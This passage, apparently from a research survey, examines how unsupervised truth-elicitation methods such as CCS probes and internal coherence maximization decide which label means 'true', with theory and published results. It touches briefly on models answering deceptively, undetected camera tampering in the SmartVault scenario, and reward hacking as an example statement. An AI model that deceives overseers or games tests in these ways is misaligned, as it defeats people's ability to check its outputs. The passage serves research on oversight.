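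Adding more rules of logic doesn't remove the need for this knowledge. Hänni, writing for a team in the SERI MATS research programme, proposed searching a model for a feature that obeys all the inference rules of a logic, not just the rule for negation. One version uses modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q", by requiring that at least one of "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" be false.

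This requirement alone doesn't settle the orientation. At least one of the three sentences is also always true, because "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a reversed labelling meets the requirement too. A logic of this kind also needs axioms, such as "if P then P", and labelling these as true rules out the reversed copy.

### When only one of several answers is right

A rule can also settle the orientation without compound sentences. Some methods, such as ICM, impose logical rules directly on the labels. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a probe that checks a model's solutions to reasoning problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the researchers group them by final answer. They make a contrast pair from each solution by adding "This is a true answer." to one copy and "This is a false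 answer." to the other.

Training combines a loss like that of CCS with two terms. One rewards the probe for giving similar probabilities to solutions with the same final answer. The other expresses the rule that exactly one of the M different answers is right, mainly through the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the answers' probabilities.

Suppose the model's answers to a problem are 12, 15 and 18, and 15 is right. A perfect probe gives them probabilities of 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so there is no penalty. The reversed probe gives 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2, for a penalty of 1. In general, the reversed probe's penalty is (M − 2)². With two answers the penalty is zero, so the rule settles the orientation only when there are at least three. (This is an inference from the formula, not a claim that Wang and colleagues make.)

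In the two-answer case, the researchers require only that one of the two answers be true. A reversed pair also meets that requirement, so this doesn't break the tie. In the table above, "exactly one of two" does break the tie because the probe also has to classify the sentence "exactly one of these is true", which adds a third label.

With three or more answers, the rule works because wrong answers outnumber right ones. That fact is again outside knowledge, and the rule also requires the right answer to be among the candidates. Wang and colleagues checked this second condition for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With ten solutions per problem, at least one was right 91% of the time.

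On the same problems with Mistral-7B, a small open model, choosing the answer from the solution the probe scored highest gave an accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 43.8% for a majority vote. Choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest total score gave 53.1%, and a version of the probe trained with labels reached 61.2%. The 50.4% is better evidence that the probe's orientation is correct, because adding up scores favours common answers even if the probe is poor. A reversed probe would give its highest score to the solution that should have scored lowest.

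Without the exactly-one rule, the figure fell from 50.4% to 38.1%. Orientation may not explain the whole drop, because the rule penalises a shortcut as well as reversal. Wang and colleagues report that without the rule, the probe tended to take this shortcut, giving a probability of 1 to every text ending in "This is a true answer." and 0 to every text with the other ending. CCS avoids the shortcut by subtracting means.

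### What the conjunction test needs

Burns and colleagues point out that CCS already requires a model that can evaluate whether a text is true and does so while processing it. A compound sentence demands more, because the model must evaluate both parts and combine them correctly. Hänni warns that connectives are ambiguous in ordinary language and suggests starting with simple cases, such as "and" and "or" sentences about the heights of famous buildings. It doesn't matter here that "or" sometimes means "one or the other but not both", because the two meanings differ only when both parts are true, and the test joins a true statement to a false one.

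The probe also has to work on compound sentences, but it need not work well, because the test only has to decide which of two clusters is true. If a probe puts 60% of "and" sentences in the right cluster and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 sentences identifies the true cluster about 98% of the time. More sentences don't help if the probe's errors are systematic.

Such systematic reversals do occur between other kinds of sentences. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports two directions related to truth in the activations of several models, mainly Llama-3-8B. Along one, true statements lie towards the same end whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, the order reverses for negated statements, so its AUROC is close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. If a probe relied on a direction with a similar reversal for "and"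 sentences, it would put the false "and" sentences in the true cluster. The conjunction test would then give the wrong orientation, and a larger sample would make that result look more certain.

Comparing "and" sentences only with one another would avoid this problem. The table below follows from the meaning of "and" and doesn't describe a published test. It assumes that A is the true group.

| Source of the two statements | "And" sentence | Probe's score if the direction carries over | Probe's score if the direction reverses |
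|---|---|---|---|
| Both from A | true | high | low |
| One from each group | false | low | high |
| Both from B | false | low | high |

In both score columns, the mixed pairs resemble the pairs from B, which identifies B as the false group. The comparison also avoids a problem with CCS's preprocessing. With only mixed pairs, every "and" sentence would be false, and subtracting their mean would remove the information about truth, as it does when every review is positive.

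Finally, the clusters have to concern truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary yes-or-no features can minimise the CCS loss. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to the rest. It would answer "yes" both to "Are whales mammals and is Lyon the capital of France?" and to the same question with "or" in place of "and". A truth probe gives the two questions opposite answers, so testing both connectives can expose some irrelevant features. It can't expose all of them, because a probe that tracks what some group of people believes would pass if those people use "and" and "or" correctly.

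### Tests on compound sentences

*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) applied the idea to CCS, using the logic of conjunctions to make the method fully unsupervised. Other researchers have run more basic tests of whether a probe trained on simple sentences still works on compound ones.

Probes trained on labelled simple statements often work on compound sentences too. Bürger and colleagues trained probes on plain and negated statements about six topics, including cities, chemical elements and animals, then tested them on "and" and "or" sentences, such as one that places Malacca in either Malaysia or Vietnam. A direction learnt from both plain and negated statements separated true compound sentences from false ones well, and adding compound sentences to the training data improved the separation only slightly. Training on plain statements alone gave a worse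 separation.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. All four had an AUROC above 0.5 on both "and" and "or" sentences, with clearly better results for "and" on three of the six topics. That is a low bar for a truth detector, but it is the right one here because the training labels had already fixed the orientation, so a score above 0.5 means that the orientation carried over to the compound sentences.

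Weaker models may not meet this condition. Bao and colleagues found that results on compound sentences were better in generally more capable models. In a separate test, probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on all six in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The best layer to probe can also differ between simple and compound sentences. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, trained on plain and negated statements, on 14 new datasets that included compound sentences. For Llama, accuracy on these datasets peaked at layer 16, two layers deeper than on simple statements. For Gemma, the results of an ordinary linear probe varied from layer to layer, while a probe that Bürger and colleagues designed to allow for negation was stable from layer 21 onwards.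 Researchers who choose a layer using simple sentences may therefore choose a poor one for the conjunction test.

Results for CCS are weaker. Roughly 500 evaluations on Llama 2 70B, and fewer on Llama 3 70B, used sentences that joined two answers to a question from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. On Llama 2, CCS probes trained on simple sentences scored 76% on simple sentences, 75% on "and" sentences and 64% on "or" sentences, while untrained probes scored between 56% and 60%. Probes trained on "and" sentences failed to transfer to simple ones, scoring only 61%. On Llama 3 that figure rose to 74%, but probes trained on simple sentences still scored only 61% on "or" sentences. Probes trained with labels reached about 97% on all three kinds of sentence in both models, so the activations contained much more information than CCS found.

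The conjunction test requires CCS to transfer from simple sentences to "and" sentences, and this transfer lowered its score by only about one percentage point on either model. But the untrained probes scored above 50%, which suggests that the evaluation used whichever orientation scored higher on each test set. If so, the 75% score shows that the boundary between true and false carried over to "and" sentences, but not that the same side of it was still the true one.

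## How much outside information fixes the labels?

The conjunction test requires knowing what "and" means. Other anchors use different knowledge, but none has to supply much information. Choosing among the K! ways to name K classes takes log₂(K!) bits, or 1 bit for two classes and about 21.8 bits for ten. The information must also be reliably connected to the true labels, which is the harder requirement to meet.

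With a perfect partition into ten groups, nine labelled examples are enough if we choose them from different groups. The first example tells us which of ten names belongs to its group, which is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. The second narrows nine remaining names to one, and so on until the ninth narrows two to one, which leaves a single name for the tenth group. If we draw examples at random from equally large groups, we need about 19 labels on average before nine of the groups have a labelled example.

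A method may also return more groups than there are classes. If true and false statements about geography and arithmetic form four separate groups, labelling each group true or false takes 4 bits. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theory, describes a more extreme case in which the classes are made up of separate curved surfaces. Without unlabelled data, no fixed number of labels is always enough to learn these classes, but once unlabelled data have revealed the surfaces, a limited number is enough to determine which surfaces belong to which class.

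### A few labelled examples

When the partition is imperfect, a labelled example can point to the wrong naming. Suppose 80% of statements are on the right side, and we choose the orientation by a majority vote over five statements, drawn at random and labelled correctly. The vote goes wrong if at most two of the five are on the right side, which has probability

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 0.058.

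The table gives the same probability for other cases.

| Labels | Partition 60% accurate | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 16% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 15% | 1.7% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |
| 101 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Each label supplies less than one bit about the orientation because it may point to the wrong one. A label provides 0.278 bits when the partition is 80% accurate, but only 0.029 bits when it is 60% accurate, so a full bit then takes at least 35 labels. The vote fails most often when accuracy is low, but a reversal also does less damage there. Reversing a 60% accurate partition lowers its accuracy by 20 points, compared with 60 points for an 80% accurate one.

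Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, prove a guarantee for any number of classes. Let m be the number of labels in the group that has fewest. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all groups, between the share of the right class and the share of the most common wrong one. A majority vote in each group then finds the right naming with probability at least

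1 − 2K² exp(−2Δ²m/9).

For two groups that are each 80% pure, Δ is 0.6, and the formula requires 64 labels per group to guarantee 95% confidence. The direct calculation gives only seven labels in total, so the guarantee is very conservative. It holds even when the groups don't match the true classes closely, as long as the right class is the most common one in every group. In experiments by Dan and colleagues, a maximum-likelihood rule did better than the vote. This rule picks the naming that makes the labelled examples most probable, so an example near a boundary counts for less than one deep inside a group.

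Random mistakes in the labels only increase the number of labels needed. If one label in five is wrong, a vote over five labels on the 80% partition fails 19% of the time instead of 6%, and adding labels lowers the failure rate again. Systematic differences between the labeled examples and the rest are worse. People may be able to label only easy examples, as in a situation that Canavan and colleagues tested in 2026. The vote then measures the partition's accuracy on easy examples alone.

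Statements known to be true have the same weakness. Tautologies and famous facts take almost no effort to label, but they resemble one another more than they resemble the statements we want to check. If a probe misclassifies one tautology, it may misclassify all of them for the same reason, so a hundred such statements could provide little more information than one.

### A known share of true statements

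Sometimes people know how common each class is without being able to label any example. Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, give the frequencies of a disease and of letters in English as examples, and use such figures to train a linear classifier without labels. The classifier's score is a sum over many features, so within each class the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The method fits two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, with the known class shares as their weights. It then estimates the classifier's expected loss from the curves and adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss.

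If 70% of examples are positive, the curve with the larger share of examples must be the positive class. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that knowing the class shares fully identifies the two curves when the shares are unequal, and that knowing only which class is more common is enough. When the shares are equal, either curve could be the positive class.

The same anchor works for several classifiers with independent errors. The three-view formula leaves a sign open, but Jaffe and colleagues derive another quantity, the average product of three classifiers' verdicts after subtracting each one's mean:

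T = −2b(1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(2π₃ − 1)

Here b is the share of true statements minus the share of false ones, and π is a classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. Suppose we know that 60% of statements are true, so b = 0.2. Three classifiers with balanced accuracies of 80% give T ≈ −0.083, and three with 20% give T ≈ +0.083, so we can use the sign of T to distinguish the two cases. We can't do this without knowing b, because b = −0.2 with balanced accuracies of 20% also gives T ≈ −0.083. When the classes are balanced, b and T are both zero, so T can't distinguish the cases even if we know b.

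So this anchor can't fix the labels for CCS as Burns and colleagues tested it, because their contrast pairs and the right answers to their questions were both balanced.

Calling the larger group true is a cruder use of the same knowledge, and it can fail even when the partition is fairly good. Suppose 60% of statements are true, and a method misplaces 30% of the true ones but only 5% of the false ones. It places 42% + 38% = 80% of all statements correctly. But the group that should be called true contains only 42% + 2% = 44% of the statements, so the rule swaps the labels and accuracy falls to 20%, however large the dataset is.

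### Sources that beat chance

In crowdsourcing, many people of unknown reliability label the same items. Weak supervision uses rough labelling rules instead of people. Both methods usually fix the labels by assuming that the sources are mostly better than guessing. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of their classifiers have a balanced accuracy above 50%, and explain that the sign ambiguity makes this assumption or a variant of it necessary. They also describe a stricter model in which every source is either always right or entirely random, which rules out sources that are worse than guessing.

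The correlations between sources divide them into two groups, and the assumption implies that the larger group beats chance. This is correct for nine sources if five are right 80% of the time and four are right 20% of the time. But if one of the five good sources were instead right only 20% of the time, the method would reverse every estimate, assigning 80% accuracy to the five bad sources and 20% to the four good ones.

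*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) starts from the related intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree. It adds logical constraints, such as that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes. If the predictions put an item in both, at least one of them is wrong. On four real datasets, the accuracy estimates were within a few percent of the true values.

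Agreement is poor evidence when most sources share an error. Suppose a set of questions targets popular misconceptions, each source is right on only 30% of them, and their errors are otherwise independent. Every pair of sources then has a correlation of (−0.4)² = 0.16, the same as if each source were right 70% of the time. A method that assumes the sources are better than chance will estimate their accuracy at 70% and label the misconceptions true. Logical constraints don't help if the misconceptions are consistent with one another.

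The assumption can also hold overall but fail in the cases that matter. If 5% of the SmartVault's videos involve camera tampering, and the labelers miss every such case but label the other videos correctly, they are right 95% of the time. They also agree on every video, including the ones they get wrong.

### A rough first labeller

An existing classifier can help determine which label is which, even if it makes many mistakes. In self-training, this classifier gives every unlabelled example a provisional label, called a pseudolabel, and a new classifier learns from these pseudolabels. Wei and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the new classifier's labels are close to the true labels, not just to a permutation of them.

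The main condition is that the pseudolabels are wrong on less than a third of each true class. Expansion must also be stronger than before. Any set no larger than the worst class's share of errors must have a neighbourhood more than three times its size. Let c be the smaller of this expansion factor and 1 divided by the worst class's error rate. Training then minimises

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement with the pseudolabels + 2c/(c − 1) × inconsistency − initial error.

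Inconsistency is again the share of examples for which an allowed alteration changes the classifier's answer. The initial error is the share of wrong pseudolabels. It is a constant, so training can ignore it. The theorem is that

Err ≤ 2/(c − 1) × initial error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ limits how often an alteration changes the true class.

Suppose the pseudolabels are wrong on 20% of each class, expansion is at least fivefold, and μ = 0.01. Then c = 5, and the error is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.01 = 12.5%.

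The proof relies on a lemma that a classifier's training score is never lower than its true error. The correct labelling disagrees with 20% of the pseudolabels and is inconsistent on at most 1% of examples, so its score is at most 1.5 × 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.01 − 0.2 = 0.125. The classifier with the lowest score also scores at most 0.125, so its error is at most 12.5%. With two classes, the exactly reversed labelling disagrees with 80% of the pseudolabels and scores at least 1, so the pseudolabels remove the symmetry between it and the correct labelling.

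To see where the lemma comes from, suppose a fully consistent classifier copies wrong pseudolabels on 6% of a class. The neighbourhood of those examples covers at least 30% of the class. At most 20% of the class has wrong pseudolabels, so neighbours with correct pseudolabels make up at least 10%. Consistency forces the classifier to give these neighbours the same wrong label. It therefore disagrees with the pseudolabels on at least 10% of the class, whereas correcting the mistake would make it disagree on only 6%.

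The bound depends on how errors are distributed across classes as well as on their average rate. If two equally large classes have error rates of 30% and 10%, the average is still 20%, but c drops to 3.33 and the bound rises to 20%, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. As the worst class's error rate approaches one third, c approaches 3 and the factor 2/(c − 1) approaches 1.

Deciding only which group gets which label takes less outside information. If fivefold expansion also holds for sets of up to half a class, the earlier theorem for learning without labels limits the error to 2%, up to permutation. The pseudolabels are then needed only to match two nearly perfect groups to their classes, and they would be enough for that even if they were wrong on 45% of each class. This is an inference from combining the two theorems. Wei and colleagues note that stronger expansion would give self-training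 a guarantee similar to the earlier one.

In the SmartVault, the labelers' judgements could serve as pseudolabels. They would fail the main condition if more than a third of thefts were too sophisticated for people to recognise, even if the labelers were very accurate overall. Expansion would also fail if sophisticated thefts looked nothing like simple ones, because the wrongly labelled thefts would have no correctly labelled neighbours.

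### Does an orientation hold on other statements?

All these anchors set the orientation on particular data, and it can reverse on other data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 1,116 labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means the probes separated true from false almost perfectly but scored false statements higher than true ones. There were far more labels than a majority vote needs, and more of the same kind would not have changed the result.

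The reversal disappears in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues explain this with two truth-related directions that Bürger and colleagues found. One reverses for negated statements, and the other is stable. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. They are about equal at layer 12, and the stable direction dominates in later layers. A researcher with only plain statements could easily pick a bad layer, because the probes are nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward.

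Other changes destroy the partition instead of reversing it. Probes trained on a counting task with two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same task with five cities, which makes them nearly useless in either orientation. Probes trained on the five-city task reached 0.82.

Whether an orientation carries over to negated statements also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same facts, so only the wording changed. The probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

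VINC-S, EleutherAI's follow-up to CCS, shows that a training objective can use labels and still leave the sign undetermined. It looks for a direction w that does well on four criteria: high variance, similar scores for paraphrases, opposite scores for contrast pairs, and a large distance between the average true and average false example. Only the last uses labels. All four depend on w through products of the form wᵀAw, which are the same for w and −w. The labels therefore help to choose the line but not which direction along it means "true". A separate step sets the sign, using the AUROC on labelled examples.

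EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best VINC-S settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for taking the difference between the average true and false activations. Both figures are above 0.5, so the orientation carried over on average, though it could still be reversed in individual layers or tasks. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

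Detecting a reversal without new labels would be useful. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) proposes two label-free measures of whether a CCS probe handles opposite statements coherently, and applies them to 16 models. Each pair of statements has a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". The probe gives each statement two probabilities, one with "Yes" added and one with "No" added.

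Polar consistency compares probabilities that should match, such as those for accepting the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one. It is near zero when they do match, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the measures with simulated probabilities for three kinds of probe:

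| | Favours the safe statement | Favours the harmful statement | "Inverted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, "Yes" | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Safe, "No" | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Harmful, "Yes" | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Harmful, "No" | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Polar consistency | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.21 |
| Contradiction index | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The "inverted" case is a probe that accepts both a statement and its opposite, not one with a reversed orientation, and the two measures detect it clearly. A probe with a reversed orientation favours the harmful statement and scores almost the same as one that favours the safe statement. The small differences come only from the numbers chosen for the example, because swapping the "Yes" and "No" probabilities of both statements leaves both formulas unchanged.

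The measures respond to meaning. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the larger models' scores changed by about 0.3 on average. But a reversed probe on a model that rejects harmful claims can give the same scores as a correct probe on a model that accepts them.

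## How do methods that prompt the model settle which label is which?

Researchers can also ask a model directly and compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Unlike the two ends of a probe's direction, these words already have meanings, so Canavan and colleagues needed correct labels to orient their unsupervised probes but not their prompts.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, also relies on the words in the prompt. It uses no labelled examples of the task, so only those words and some consistency rules can distinguish a labelling from a copy with the labels permuted.

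### How ICM searches for labels

ICM starts with a pretrained model, which has learnt to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Each example ends with an unfinished sentence, "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". To test how well a label fits the others, ICM puts all the other examples and their current labels in the prompt. The mutual predictability of a labelled set D is

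P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can recognise, such as mathematical correctness.

Labelling everything "True" also makes each label easy to predict from the rest. ICM therefore counts the contradictions in the set, I(D), and uses the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. At 50, contradictions cost little. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a pair costs 2 points, and raising the probability of a single label from 0.50 to just over 0.52 makes up for it. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly:

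1. Label a few randomly chosen examples at random, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, with or without a label, and give it the label that the model finds more probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises U. Otherwise, accept it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in the score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

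The last step resembles simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. With the paper's settings, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 1% of the time at step 2,000. In tests with 128 examples, the search took two to four steps per example. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt.

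### Where the names come from

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about which of two actions is more harmless. The rule is that "A is more harmless than B" and "B is more harmless than A" must get different labels, which leaves four labellings:

| Statement | Sensible | Sensible, reversed | Mixed | Mixed, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | false | true | false | true |
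| Honesty is more harmless than lying | true | false | true | false |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | false | true | true | false |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | true | false | false | true |

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them by cheating.)

The two mixed labellings have low mutual predictability because they don't follow the model's concept of harmlessness. The first two columns contain the same partition with opposite labels, and the rule allows both. Wen and colleagues explain that the model assigns a higher probability to "True" for both honesty and correct code than to "False" for both, so the sensible labelling scores higher.

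The model's understanding of the words in the prompt therefore settles which label is which. The wording of the statements matters as well as the words "True" and "False". If the statements used "harmful" instead of "harmless", the sensible labels would be reversed. In their announcement of ICM, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs human input such as a task description.

In a comment on the same announcement, Fabien Roger, one of the paper's authors, described a version of the idea that doesn't rely on label words. He adapted it to probes on Llama 2 13B by searching for consistent labels that a probe could predict from one another. On most datasets, these probes did about as well as probes trained with correct labels. But Roger scored each probe by its AUROC or 1 minus its AUROC, whichever was higher, so he still used the correct labels to choose the direction.

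The model's own answers could orient such a probe. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of questions, the model's answers are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 56% of questions, and choosing the orientation that agrees more often with the answers fails less than 1% of the time with 400 questions. If the answers are right only 48% of the time, it fails about two times in three. (This is a calculation, not a published test.)

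### Can reversed examples teach a reversed meaning?

Language models also learn from the examples in their prompts. If those examples all have reversed labels, the model may treat "True" as meaning false and confidently predict the reversed label for the next example. The reversed set would then also have high mutual predictability.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, compare mutual predictability with a related score they call coherence. It predicts each label only from the ones before it, and the sum of the logarithms gives the joint probability of the whole set. The difference matters for orientation, as an imaginary model can illustrate. Suppose it starts out 99.9% sure that people use "True" and "False" in the usual way, and gives a 0.1% chance to their having swapped the words. Once it knows the convention, it predicts each label with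 90% confidence. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

| Labels in the set | Probability of each label given the others, usual names | Same, reversed names | Lead of usual names in mutual predictability | Lead of usual names in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 11% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 90% | 44% | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 90% | 90% | 0.001 | 6.9 |

(Both leads are in natural logarithms.) With eight labels, the model learns the swapped convention from the other seven when it predicts each one, so mutual predictability hardly distinguishes the two sets. Coherence still distinguishes them, because the model has to predict the first few labels before it has adapted to the swap. Mutual predictability can therefore settle which label is which only if the examples don't override the model's usual use of the labels.

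Small models do resist reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight small open models examples with correct or reversed labels. On one collection of reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% correctly as positive or negative without examples, 92.5% after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight reversed ones. A model that had fully adopted the reversed meaning would have scored below 10%, but this one predicted the reversed labels only about as well as chance.

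*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that models gain the ability to follow reversed labels as they get larger, although the accuracy of the GPT-3 models it tested fell only to the level of guessing. In a large model with many examples in its prompt, ICM's score may therefore favour the usual label names only slightly.

The search provides some protection even then. Random starting labels are about half right and half wrong, so they don't teach a reversed meaning, and the model's ordinary use of the words determines the next labels. Wen and colleagues also tested the worst case, in which all the starting labels were wrong, using Llama 8B on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell only moderately, which they attribute to the repeated relabelling gradually correcting early mistakes. Krishna Kumar's result, though on a different task, suggests why this is possible. After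 eight reversed examples, a model of similar size still gave the right label almost half the time.

### Which consistency rules exclude a reversed labelling?

ICM's rules could also help to fix the names. The paper describes two of them:

| Rule | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Does the rule allow the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different answers can't both be true (three answers) | true, false, false | false, true, true | no |
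| Two different answers can't both be true (two answers) | true, false | false, true | yes |
| Exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" is true | true, false | false, true | yes |

The first rule is for questions with several proposed answers, such as mathematics problems. If one of M different answers is right, the reversed labelling marks the other M − 1 as true, which creates (M − 1)(M − 2)/2 contradictory pairs, or one pair for three answers and six for five. Like the exactly-one rule of Wang and colleagues, the rule works because wrong answers outnumber right ones.

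The comparison rule can't settle which label is which because, like negation, it still holds when every label is flipped. ICM uses this rule for Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless, and for guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. On these tasks, which label means "true" depends entirely on how the model understands the prompt.

Wen and colleagues also ran ICM without the rules. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label, so the rule was crucial there, but only to rule out constant answers. On TruthfulQA, the results were only moderately worse without the rule, so the prompt's words alone must have been enough to get most of the labels right.

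### Results

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two tasks. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the models judge whether a proposed answer is correct.

| Task | Pretrained model, asked directly | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
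| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from a single human annotator per example, and the test labels came from a majority vote of four annotators. On the other tasks, they were the datasets' correct labels.

These accuracies are for ICM's labels as given, whereas the CCS scores on the same tasks use the better of the two orientations. Reversing ICM's labels on TruthfulQA would have given an accuracy of about 9%. ICM therefore got both the partition and the names mostly right.

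The revised version of the paper, from January 2026, also applies the method to a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. This variant starts from the model's own answers for all the examples instead of eight random labels, so the model's use of the label words determines which label is which from the first step.

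*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM's labels matched human judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. In a second collection, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. Even the weaker result was above 50%, so ICM had not swapped the two labels.

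Wen and colleagues designed one task so that ICM would fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. In the prompt, they asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with how the model judges poems. ICM's labels follow the ordinary meaning of the words in the prompt, even if the researcher privately means something else. By the same reasoning, someone who used "better" to mean "worse" would get a good partition with the labels reversed.

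### Random examples come close

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests simpler methods on the same datasets, which helps show how much of this success depends on ICM's search. One method puts a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, half "True" and half "False". This closed 53–93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with 16 correct ones.

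Random labels show the model the format of the task and the two possible answers, but contain no information about which word belongs to which group. Since accuracy was well above 50%, the model must already have matched the words to the right groups. This is stronger evidence for the role of the words than ICM's own results, because here neither a search nor a consistency rule could have produced that match.

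A method that combined two further steps closed 83–100% of the gap. The first step, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the examples in the next. Shrivastava and colleagues put the model's direct answers in prompts of eight examples, then put the resulting answers in prompts of 128. The second step, applied between rounds, makes the labels consistent with one another. On GSM8K, for instance, it finds the solution that the model rates most likely to be true, labels it and all solutions with the same answer "True", and labels the rest "False". If the model rates no solution as more likely true than false, it labels them all "False".

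None of these methods directly maximises mutual predictability, though bootstrapping may increase it as a side effect. In a note added to the comment on ICM's announcement, Roger, who also worked on the follow-up, expressed more doubt that mutual predictability was essential.

The simple methods matched training on correct labels only when the training set was small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55%. With that many examples, correct labels probably teach the model something new, which a method that only draws out existing knowledge can't do.

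Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% but fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. An accuracy of 46% is close to chance, so the Alpaca run lost the partition instead of reversing it. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to measure accuracy.

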